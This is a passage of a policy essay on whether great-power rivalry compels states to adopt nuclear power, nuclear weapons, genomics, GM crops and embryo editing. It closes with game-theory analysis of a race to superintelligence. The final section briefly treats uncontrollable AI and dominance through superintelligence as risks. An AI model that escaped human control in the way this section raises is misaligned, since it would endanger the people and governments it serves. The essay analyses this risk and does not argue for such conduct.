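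Countries also differ over what to do with used fuel. Reprocessing separates out plutonium and uranium that reactors can use again, but a state can also make bombs from the plutonium. India used plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada in its 1974 nuclear test. The test helped lead the United States to stop supporting commercial reprocessing soon afterwards, partly to discourage other countries from doing it. France responded differently and continued reprocessing, and recycled fuel now provides about 17 percent of its electricity.

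### Is nuclear power becoming harder to refuse?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war revived the energy fears of the 1970s by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil and gas. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) reports that many governments have since confirmed or strengthened their nuclear plans or extended the lives of old reactors. By mid-2026, nearly 90 GW of nuclear capacity was under construction, the most in more than 35 years, and more than 50 countries had plans or targets for nuclear power.

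Several governments had already begun to reverse earlier limits. In 2015, France set a target of cutting nuclear power's share of electricity to 50 percent by 2025. It later postponed the deadline to 2035, then dropped the target in 2023, and now plans six new reactors. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, but three of its five remaining reactors closed that year. In Germany, former plant managers wrote to the government in June 2026 to argue that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Restarting a plant becomes harder as engineers dismantle it and its staff find other work, so a government that waits gradually loses the option, even if the law could still allow it.

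The United States has the largest ambitions. President Trump's executive orders of May 2025 set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. To reach 400 GW, the country would have to add more than 12 GW a year from now on. France added about 4 GW a year at its peak in the 1980s, though with a much smaller economy. In late 2026 the World Nuclear Association still listed no American power reactor under construction.

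Competition in AI has increased demand for electricity. Lederer (2026), in *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*, reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expects data centres and technology companies to help drive nuclear power's growth. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island if its owner could restart it. But data centres can also run on gas, and companies in a hurry often prefer gas turbines because they can install them sooner. Competition in AI may therefore force a country to find more electricity without forcing it to use nuclear power.

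Substitutes for nuclear power still matter a great deal. *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026) reports that nuclear generation grew by 1 percent in 2025 while total electricity generation grew by 2.7 percent, reducing the nuclear share to 8.4 percent. WISE (2026), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, contrasts 4.4 GW of new reactors in 2025 with about 793 GW of new wind and solar. The comparison exaggerates the gap because a reactor runs for far more hours a year than a solar panel, but even after a generous correction, wind and solar added tens of times as much electricity.

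The IAEA's projections for global nuclear capacity in 2060 range from 696 to 1,284 GW, compared with 377 GW at the end of 2025. Much of the difference comes from decisions about existing plants. In the high projection, 70 percent of today's capacity is still running in 2060, while in the low one almost two-thirds of today's reactors have closed. Some countries get the benefits of nuclear power without running reactors. Italy shut its last ones in 1990 and is now Europe's largest importer of electricity, most of which ultimately comes from France.

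### Kennedy's forecast

Nuclear weapons should be much harder to refuse if the substitutes argument is right, and many people in the 1960s expected them to spread quickly. In March 1963, when four countries had tested them, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have them in the 1970s. He was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, so this was a warning about what could happen without one.

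Nine states have nuclear weapons today. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China first tested them between 1945 and 1964. India followed in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed that it has them, but most experts believe it built its first around 1967. South Africa built some and destroyed them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and sent them to Russia. Researchers count roughly 30 states that at least explored building nuclear weapons.

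Nuclear weapons clearly fail the test of inevitability set out earlier, which requires at least 90 percent of capable states to adopt a technology within 20 years of its first successful use. Five states had nuclear weapons in 1965, 20 years after Hiroshima. If only one other state had been able to build them by then, the share would have been 83 percent, and there were several, including West Germany and Canada, which had taken part in the wartime bomb project. Adoption is low even without the deadline, as 24 of the 31 countries that now operate power reactors have no nuclear weapons.

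Running a reactor does not prove a country could build a bomb, because many countries buy their reactors and fuel abroad. But Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil can enrich uranium, and Japan also owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. These states have the skills and industry to produce weapons within a few years if their governments decided to.

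### Why have capable states held back?

Many states that could build nuclear weapons are under a "nuclear umbrella", meaning that an ally has promised to defend them with its own. This promise gives a government a reason not to build weapons, and gives the ally a way to put pressure on it. In a 2015 article on West Germany, the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued that American threats to withdraw military support did much to end the country's nuclear ambitions. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew an army division. American officials then threatened to cut military and economic ties, and in 1976 South Korea gave up plans for a French reprocessing plant that could have supplied the plutonium. Taiwan abandoned similar work under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988.

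The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is another kind of exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and allow IAEA inspections. In return, they receive access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. Almost every country has joined, but India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have not. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

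The treaty's own effect is hard to measure, because states that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse it. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were considerably less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Even if the treaty changed few governments' plans, it could have helped by showing each government that its neighbours were not building these weapons.

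Outside powers have also used sanctions and force. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that sanctions are more effective than they look, because the threat of sanctions deters the states most dependent on American trade and aid from starting a programme at all. Researchers who examine only the countries under sanctions mostly see those willing to endure them. Force has a more doubtful record. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put more money and people into a secret enrichment programme. American aircraft struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, before the war of 2026. In October 2026 Grossi was still calling for his inspectors to return to Iran, and without them outsiders know less about what remains there.

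Some governments decided against nuclear weapons mainly for domestic reasons. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, worked towards a bomb in the 1950s. But the ruling Social Democrats were divided, military leaders came to prefer spending the money on conventional forces, and the country signed the NPT in 1968. Swedish officials may also have hoped for American help in a war, so fear of the Soviet Union did not necessarily favour a bomb. Under military rule, the long-standing rivals Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear programmes with possible military uses. Elected governments wound them down, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen argued that countries' nuclear choices differed because their leaders had different plans for staying in power. Leaders who relied on foreign trade and investment had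 more to lose from a bomb than those who relied on economic self-sufficiency and nationalism.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its apartheid government made six bombs from uranium it had enriched itself. It faced an arms embargo and feared Soviet influence in the region, and Cuba had sent tens of thousands of troops to Angola. The government built the bombs partly to gain protection. If an invasion threatened, officials planned to reveal them so that the United States would step in.

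By 1989 the danger had receded. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops, the Cold War was ending, and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end South Africa's isolation. He ordered the bombs dismantled, and the country joined the NPT in 1991. He told parliament about the programme only in 1993. Some historians suspect that the government also wanted to keep the weapons from a future African National Congress government. South Africa kept its civilian reactors, which supplied 5.5 percent of its electricity in 2025. The case supports Dafoe's theory in one respect, since the government built the bombs under threat and dismantled them when the threat faded. But it also shows that a state can give up a powerful weapon it has already paid for when the pressure falls.

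North Korea made the opposite choice under much heavier pressure. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. After its first nuclear test in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions and later tightened them several times, but North Korea had carried out five more tests by 2017. According to Lederer, its programme is still growing without IAEA oversight.

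The tools that worked on South Korea had little effect on the North. Its leaders depended less on foreign trade, and their artillery within range of Seoul made attacking them very dangerous. They had a defence treaty with China but little reason to rely on it after China recognised South Korea in 1992. North Korean officials have also pointed to Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and rebels overthrew him with NATO's help in 2011.

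North Korea's nuclear weapons may have helped the Kim family stay in power, but they did not make the country prosperous. South Korea, which has relied on an American security guarantee, has an economy dozens of times larger. If competition selects for overall national power, the South has done much better despite having no nuclear weapons of its own.

### Does an ally's arsenal count as a substitute?

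Barnett and colleagues could reply that most states that could build nuclear weapons have a substitute, because they can rely on another country's. This reply should be checked against the 24 countries that have power reactors but no nuclear weapons of their own.

| Position in late 2026 | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Allied with the United States | Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Japan, Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden | 14 |
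| Allied with Russia | Belarus | 1 |
| Uncertain | Armenia, which froze its role in a Russian-led alliance in 2024 | 1 |
| No known nuclear guarantee | Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Mexico, South Africa, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | 8 |

The reply applies to about two-thirds of them. It would apply to more if the list included countries without reactors, such as Germany and Italy, which host American nuclear weapons. But Finland joined NATO only in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after both had gone without nuclear weapons or a formal guarantee for more than half a century. The eight countries at the bottom of the table have different explanations, including coercion for Iran and a lack of dangerous neighbours for Mexico.

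An ally's nuclear umbrella does not always replace a national arsenal either. Britain and France both belonged to NATO when they tested their first weapons. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and he wanted France to make its own decisions. A guarantee is cheaper than a national programme, but it leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to a foreign government, and states have disagreed about whether that is good enough.

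Counting alliances as substitutes for a country's own nuclear weapons also changes what the argument about competition predicts. If treaties, friendly neighbours and strong conventional forces count too, almost any country's refusal to build nuclear weapons is consistent with the argument. The more useful conclusion is that rivalry may require an alliance to have a technology without requiring each member to adopt it. The United States and its allies as a group would have found it very hard to do without nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union had them, but Japan, as one of those allies, could do without its own.

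The argument therefore fits nuclear power, where countries with good alternatives have chosen freely and none has faced ruin for refusing. But it doesn't explain why most states capable of building nuclear weapons went without them, even though nothing else does the same job. This may be partly because the weapons offer most states less than their destructive power suggests. They can deter an invasion, but they add nothing to economic growth, and they did not prevent American defeat in Vietnam or Soviet failure in Afghanistan. States' restraint with nuclear weapons is therefore weaker evidence about how they would treat technologies that would make them richer.

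If security guarantees reduce demand for nuclear weapons, doubts about those guarantees should increase it. In October 2026, Grossi told the UN of worrying reports that other countries, which he did not name, were talking about acquiring nuclear weapons. Polls in South Korea in recent years have found that around 70 percent of people want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, and its engineers could probably build one within a few years. But South Korea buys its enriched uranium abroad and earns a large part of its income from exports, so sanctions could hurt it far more than they have hurt North Korea.

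## What has rivalry decided in genomics, and what has it left open?

Unlike nuclear weapons, genomics can make a country richer. It relies on two techniques, sequencing and gene editing. Sequencing reads the order of the chemical units that make up DNA. A human genome, which is one full set of a person's DNA, has about three billion pairs of these units. Gene editing changes their order at a chosen place. In CRISPR, the most widely used method, a short guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, the gene may stop working or take up a new sequence that scientists supply.

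The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. An ordinary hospital can now afford work that once needed a government's budget. But the pressure on a government to adopt genomics depends on the use. A new drug can earn money within about a decade, while a baby with edited DNA will not start work for about twenty years.

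### Sequencing and genetic data

China entered large-scale sequencing by buying foreign equipment. In 2010 the Shenzhen company BGI ordered 128 machines from Illumina, the American market leader, and became the world's largest sequencing centre. In 2013 it bought Complete Genomics, a smaller American company, after the American government had reviewed and allowed the purchase. BGI used the company's technology to develop its own machines, which a BGI affiliate, MGI Tech, now sells in competition with Illumina.

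As relations worsened, China and the United States both came to treat genetic data as a strategic asset. In 2019 China tightened its rules on foreign access to Chinese genetic samples and data. An American rule that took effect in April 2025 bars companies from sending genomic data on more than 100 Americans to China and several other countries. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) wants the United States to collect and protect more biological data, and proposes a single place where researchers could find high-quality data.

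In October 2026 the United States began blocking imports from BGI, its subsidiary BGI Genomics and MGI Tech. Tang (2026) reports in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that the Department of Homeland Security accused them of using materials from Xinjiang or helping the regional government to recruit forced labour there. BGI denied this, and China called the ban political manipulation. The Pentagon had already labelled all three Chinese military companies. The United States imposed the ban under a law against forced labour, so rivalry may not be the only reason for it, but the ban also shuts a competitor of Illumina out of the American market.

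Governments still differ over whose DNA they collect and on what terms. In Britain, about half a million volunteers gave samples to UK Biobank, a charity that lets approved scientists around the world study their genomes. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65, with or without their consent. Competition with a foreign power can explain why a state wants a large genetic database, but not why the police would run it.

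### Medicines and biomanufacturing

The Chinese government has backed biotechnology for two decades. A 2006 national science plan listed it as a frontier technology, and a plan for the "bioeconomy" followed in 2022. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan named biomanufacturing, which uses living cells to make drugs, chemicals and materials, as a future source of growth.

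China's drug development has grown quickly. Bloomberg, using data from the research firm Norstella, counted more than 1,250 new drugs that entered development in China in 2024, compared with about 1,440 in the United States. NSCEB reports that Chinese spending on biopharmaceutical research rose 400-fold in a decade, though the multiple is so large partly because China spent little at the start.

Faster regulation also helped. In 2018 the Chinese regulator began to let clinical trials start if it had raised no objection within 60 working days. The United States already had a similar rule with a 30-day limit. China became more competitive here by copying an American procedure, without having to be laxer than the United States.

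NSCEB wants the United States to slow China down and to spend at least $15 billion over five years to attract private investment. Its report opens with a fictional scenario in which Beijing withholds a cancer cure from Americans during a crisis over Taiwan. The real precedent it cites is China's decision in late 2024 to cut off supplies of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. A complete cut-off could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of its output, according to a government estimate in the report. Losing a drug that nothing can replace would do far more harm. But the danger comes from relying on one supplier, and a government can reduce that danger by stockpiling the drug or having it made in allied countries, whoever invents it.

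The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) reports that the commission that issued this warning finished its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding for elite universities and pushed a quarter of the drug regulator's staff out of government.

Congress did act on the commission's warning about Chinese suppliers by passing the BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) explains that the act forbids federal agencies to buy equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern". Agencies also may not hire a contractor that uses those companies' products on the federal contract. Private firms can still use Chinese suppliers for work outside those contracts.

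The law will take effect slowly. The White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish its first list of companies. Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) sets out the later steps: guidance within 180 days of the list, new procurement rules within a year of the guidance, and prohibitions 60 or 90 days after that. If officials meet each deadline on its last day, the first prohibitions will begin in August 2028, four months after the commission's three-year window closes. Many contracts signed before then will stay exempt until 2033.

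Meanwhile, American companies have kept buying from China. WuXi AppTec, which develops and manufactures drugs for other companies, earned $4.6 billion from American clients in 2025, up 34 percent from the year before and equal to 72 percent of its revenue, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026). In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on its list of Chinese military companies, which made it a candidate for the BIOSECURE list. Zhang reported at the time, in *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* (2026), that analysts expected Western drug makers to keep working with Chinese firms because of their lower costs. WuXi AppTec sued, and a federal judge ruled for it in August. The Pentagon took it off the list in November but kept the right to put it back.

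The Treasury has also proposed restricting American investment in Chinese biotechnology. Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*, note that the October 2026 proposal covers buying shares and forming joint ventures but doesn't specifically mention licensing, one of the most common ways for large drug companies to get Chinese medicines. The Treasury itself warned that restrictions could harm public health and American business. Rivalry has led the American and Chinese governments to support their industries and worry about supplies, but how much the two countries trade still depends heavily on price, the courts and patients' needs.

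### Modified and edited crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops usually carry a gene from another species, most often one that lets the plant survive a weedkiller or produce a toxin against insects. A gene-edited crop may contain only a small change to its own DNA, one that could also arise naturally. Farmers began to plant GM crops widely in 1996. They have since planted them on 209.8 million hectares in 27 countries, according to *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops*.

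| | GM crops | Edited crops |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Widely grown since 1996; about 38% of the world's GM area in 2019 | A court struck down new exemptions in 2024, but many edited plants also escape GM regulation under the older rules |
| China | Cotton since the late 1990s; maize and soybeans only recently | Simpler safety review since 2022 if the plant contains no foreign DNA |
| European Union | One type of maize, in Spain and Portugal | GM rules until July 2028; then many edited plants count as conventional |

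China kept GM maize and soybeans from its own farmers for more than twenty years, partly because the public distrusted GM food. This caution is surprising, since China is a rival of the United States and its leaders worry a great deal about food supplies. China could wait because it imported tens of millions of tonnes of GM soybeans a year, mostly from Brazil and the United States, for animal feed and cooking oil. As relations with Washington worsened, depending on these imports looked riskier. In late 2023 the government licensed companies to sell GM maize and soybean seed. Rivalry probably hastened the decision, but only after a long delay that had done China no obvious strategic harm.

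Europe also imports GM soybeans for its livestock while growing almost no GM crops itself. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the same law as older GM plants. In June 2026 the EU adopted a new law to replace that approach. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the EU's most radical change to GM regulation in three decades. The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says the new rules will apply only from 17 July 2028.

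The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes the two categories the law creates. Plants with changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding will be checked and then count as conventional, with a label on the seed but not on the food. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GM label. Organic farmers may not use either kind. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law. Safe Food Advocacy Europe, a campaign group quoted in AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), objects that shoppers won't be able to identify foods in the first category.

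Competition was one motive for the change. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026), member states' governments wanted to reduce dependence on other countries and let European producers compete on equal terms. The rules will start to apply ten years after the court's ruling, and Europe will still have stricter rules than the United States.

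### What did Europe's caution cost?

The best estimates of what bans cost come from Hansen and Wingender (2022), in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, who studied 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. A simple comparison of countries could mistake good weather or better tractors for an effect of GM seeds. They therefore compared crops that have GM varieties with crops that do not, in countries that approved GM crops and in countries that did not:

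effect = (maize growth − wheat growth) with GM maize − (maize growth − wheat growth) without it

Growth here means growth in yields, the harvest per hectare. Suppose a country approves GM maize, and its maize yields then rise by 25 percent and its wheat yields by 15 percent. In countries that ban GM maize, both yields rise by 15 percent. The estimated gain from GM maize under this method would be about 10 percentage points.

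Hansen and Wingender found that GM crops added about $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019, and that without bans they would have added another $69 billion. But they found no effect on maize or soybean yields in countries with incomes and climates like those of the United States. GM crops protect against pests and weeds, which do more damage in warm countries where farmers have less money to fight them. Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM maize could raise yields by as much as 64 percent in a country like India.

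Europe therefore probably lost little of its maize harvest, though it may have lost more in other crops, such as rapeseed. Its caution seems to have hurt poorer countries more, because trade can press a country to refuse a technology as well as to adopt it. Many African governments banned GM crops partly to protect their exports to Europe. Mexico approved GM soybeans in 2012 and then withdrew the permission because its honey producers feared losing European customers.

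Europe's share of world investment in agricultural research and development also fell, from a third in the mid-1990s to less than 10 percent in 2013, according to *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security*, which attributes the decline to European regulation. Rising investment elsewhere would have reduced Europe's share too, so regulation may explain only part of the fall. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* cites an estimate that getting one new GM variety through European regulation costs €10–20 million. A large seed company can afford that more easily than a university or a small firm.

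People with coeliac disease cannot tolerate gluten. *Development of Wheat With Hypoimmunogenic Gluten Obstructed by the Gene Editing Policy* argued in 2018 that a wheat safe for them would be too expensive for smaller companies to develop because of European rules, and that researchers were moving to American start-ups such as Calyxt. Calyxt worked under looser rules but still ran short of money, and it merged with another company in 2023.

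None of these losses comes close to national ruin. Farming provides less than 2 percent of the EU's economic output. Even if caution had reduced Europe's farm output by a tenth, which the evidence on yields does not suggest, the loss would be less than 0.2 percent of the economy and would not necessarily grow from year to year. Using a preliminary model, Barbosa, Han and colleagues (2025) find in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* that today's GM crops lower world crop prices by only about 1.3 percent. They expect larger gains from future varieties that resist heat or drought.

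With so little at stake economically, domestic politics could decide whether a country approved GM crops. Hansen and Wingender found that approving and banning countries had similar incomes and farm productivity before the crops arrived. European farmers and biotech companies wanted the technology as much as American ones did. But GM crops reached Europe during the mad cow disease scandal, when people had little trust in food regulators, and the slow approval process gave opponents time to organise. Something similar happened in Latin America, where Colombia allowed field trials and risk assessments at the same time and approved GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peru required one after the other, and the attempt to introduce GM crops there failed.

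### The first edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent infection by washing the sperm before fertilisation. Neither girl received the natural mutation known to give resistance to HIV, and one kept a normal copy of the gene. A third edited child was born in 2019.

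Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided oversight. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. NSCEB calls him "ostensibly rogue" and stresses that he was soon back in a laboratory, hinting that China tolerated his work. But China tightened its law after his experiment. Since March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, and 2024 guidelines rule out clinical research on heritable editing.

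Scientists also called for wider limits. In March 2019, 18 researchers and ethicists from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, proposed in *Nature* that governments ban heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. In May 2025, several societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions. None explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications for heritable editing.

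Private companies are now testing these limits. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, and Preventive, in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that they would study embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive has raised about $30 million, with backing from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his husband. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will first find out whether the method is safe. So far the pressure has come from investors and would-be parents rather than from states afraid of falling behind.

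### Norms or slow payoffs?

Barnett and colleagues explained the absence of human cloning by its slow payoff, and the same could be true of heritable editing. Suppose a state edits a share f of all embryos every year, people work from the age of 22 to 65, and the same number are born each year. After t years, for t between 22 and 65, the share of edited people in the workforce is

f × (t − 22) / 43

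If the state edits one embryo in ten, 4.2 percent of its workers will have been edited after 40 years. If each of them is 10 percent more productive than other workers, the economy will be about 0.4 percent larger, a gain roughly equal to the estimated yearly cost of Germany's exit from nuclear power. Even this estimate is optimistic, because thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, most of them only slightly, and nobody knows how to change many of them at once without causing harm.

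The slow payoff explains why no government feels forced to edit embryos, but not why so many forbid it. Governments that cared only about national advantage would have had little reason to ban it or, in China's case, to imprison a scientist whose work had made the country the first to produce gene-edited babies. A better explanation is concern for the children, who cannot consent, and for their descendants. Chinese leaders may also have wanted to protect their country's scientific reputation, but the experiment could damage that reputation only because people elsewhere thought it was wrong.

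Norms and slow payoffs therefore probably both discourage states from editing embryos, and it is hard to know how well the norms would hold alone. Couples at risk of passing on a disease also have a good alternative to editing, since they can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. States have been much less cautious about using CRISPR on people who are already ill, where the benefits come quickly and descendants don't inherit the change. Britain and the United States both approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in late 2023.

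Fear of a rival could weaken the norms long before anyone saw a benefit. NSCEB asks what it would mean for world order if China found a biological way to enhance people's cognitive abilities. If governments came to believe that a rival was secretly doing this, some might want their own programme. China's criminal law would not fully reassure them, since a state can secretly break its own rules.

### Biological weapons

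Biological weapons are a harder test of restraint because their effects would come within days or weeks. The United States began to develop them during the Second World War and had tested them extensively by the 1960s. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced them without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and ordered existing stocks destroyed.

Nixon had strategic reasons as well as moral ones. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons were unpredictable on a battlefield, and they might give poorer states a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that the country would be safer if nobody developed them.

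The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, joined it, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new methods of genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

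In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

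Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. This was a severe security dilemma, because the same laboratories can make vaccines or weapons and neither side could inspect the other's. The treaty did not stop a determined state from building biological weapons. But the United States did not fall behind, even though it complied for two decades while the Soviet Union cheated. The secret programme added little to what Soviet nuclear weapons already provided, and it could not deter anyone who did not know about it.

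Countries could therefore show restraint without trusting each other, but restraint was easier for a country with a strong substitute. It may become harder as genomics makes biological weapons cheaper to develop. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. The US State Department said in 2024 that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, although both belong to the treaty.

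## Does rivalry make a race to superintelligence rational?

AI can make a country richer, as genomics can. Some researchers also think that its most advanced forms could harm the country that builds them, much as a germ weapon could. Governments therefore have to decide separately how widely to use AI in hospitals, factories and armed forces, and whether to try to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

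Refusing to use AI at all would probably do a country great harm. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) compares AI with the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. From 1830 to 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late. China's share of the world's manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900. Britain industrialised before Germany, yet both grew rich, so these figures support using a technology widely but not necessarily being the first to use it.

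A race to superintelligence would be different if the winner could permanently dominate every other country, or if nobody could control what the winner had built.

### The case for being first

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief behind such a race the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over improving AI, which would speed up progress and let the leading country pull further and further ahead. That country could use its AI to design cyberweapons, drone swarms and missile defences that would eventually let it disarm its rivals with little harm to itself.

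Under these conditions, a small lead could matter a great deal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the earlier pace.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the survival of the free world is at stake, because he expects superintelligence to give its owners complete military dominance. He wants the United States to pull clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that a coalition of democracies can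 turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one. He calls the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Other supporters add that a comfortable lead would allow the country ahead to make its systems safe before a rival caught up.

American officials make similar arguments. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Lawfare quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI's aims match those of humans. But many people who talk of a race want only to keep the United States' general lead in technology, which is a much less risky aim than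 building superintelligence.

The case for racing is strongest if the winner could disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would be possible. He argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find every submarine or shoot down every missile, even if the attacker had superintelligence (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance. If Fearon is right, a country that came second could still deter an attack, so countries would have much less reason to take large risks to be first.

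### Two games

Game theory shows more exactly where supporters and opponents of a race disagree. Suppose two rival states each choose either to race for superintelligence or to restrain themselves, using ordinary AI but not building superintelligence. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the states, where higher is better.

| This state's choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
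|---|---|---|
| Restrain (both games) | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A state that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain that its rival would hold back would still gain by racing.

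In the trust dilemma, shared danger has cut the value of racing alone to 2. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, but racing is still the best reply to racing. The right choice depends on p, the chance that the rival restrains:

value of restraint = 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

value of racing = 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means when p is above one half.

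A high enough risk of disaster turns one game into the other. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in a disaster, such as a war or an AI that nobody can control. If d is the chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 4(1 − d). Restraint is the best reply to restraint only if d is above 25 percent, and a state should restrain itself only if p is above 1/(4d).

| Chance of disaster (d) | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
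|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | Race even if certain |
| 30% | 2.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 75% | 1 | 33% |

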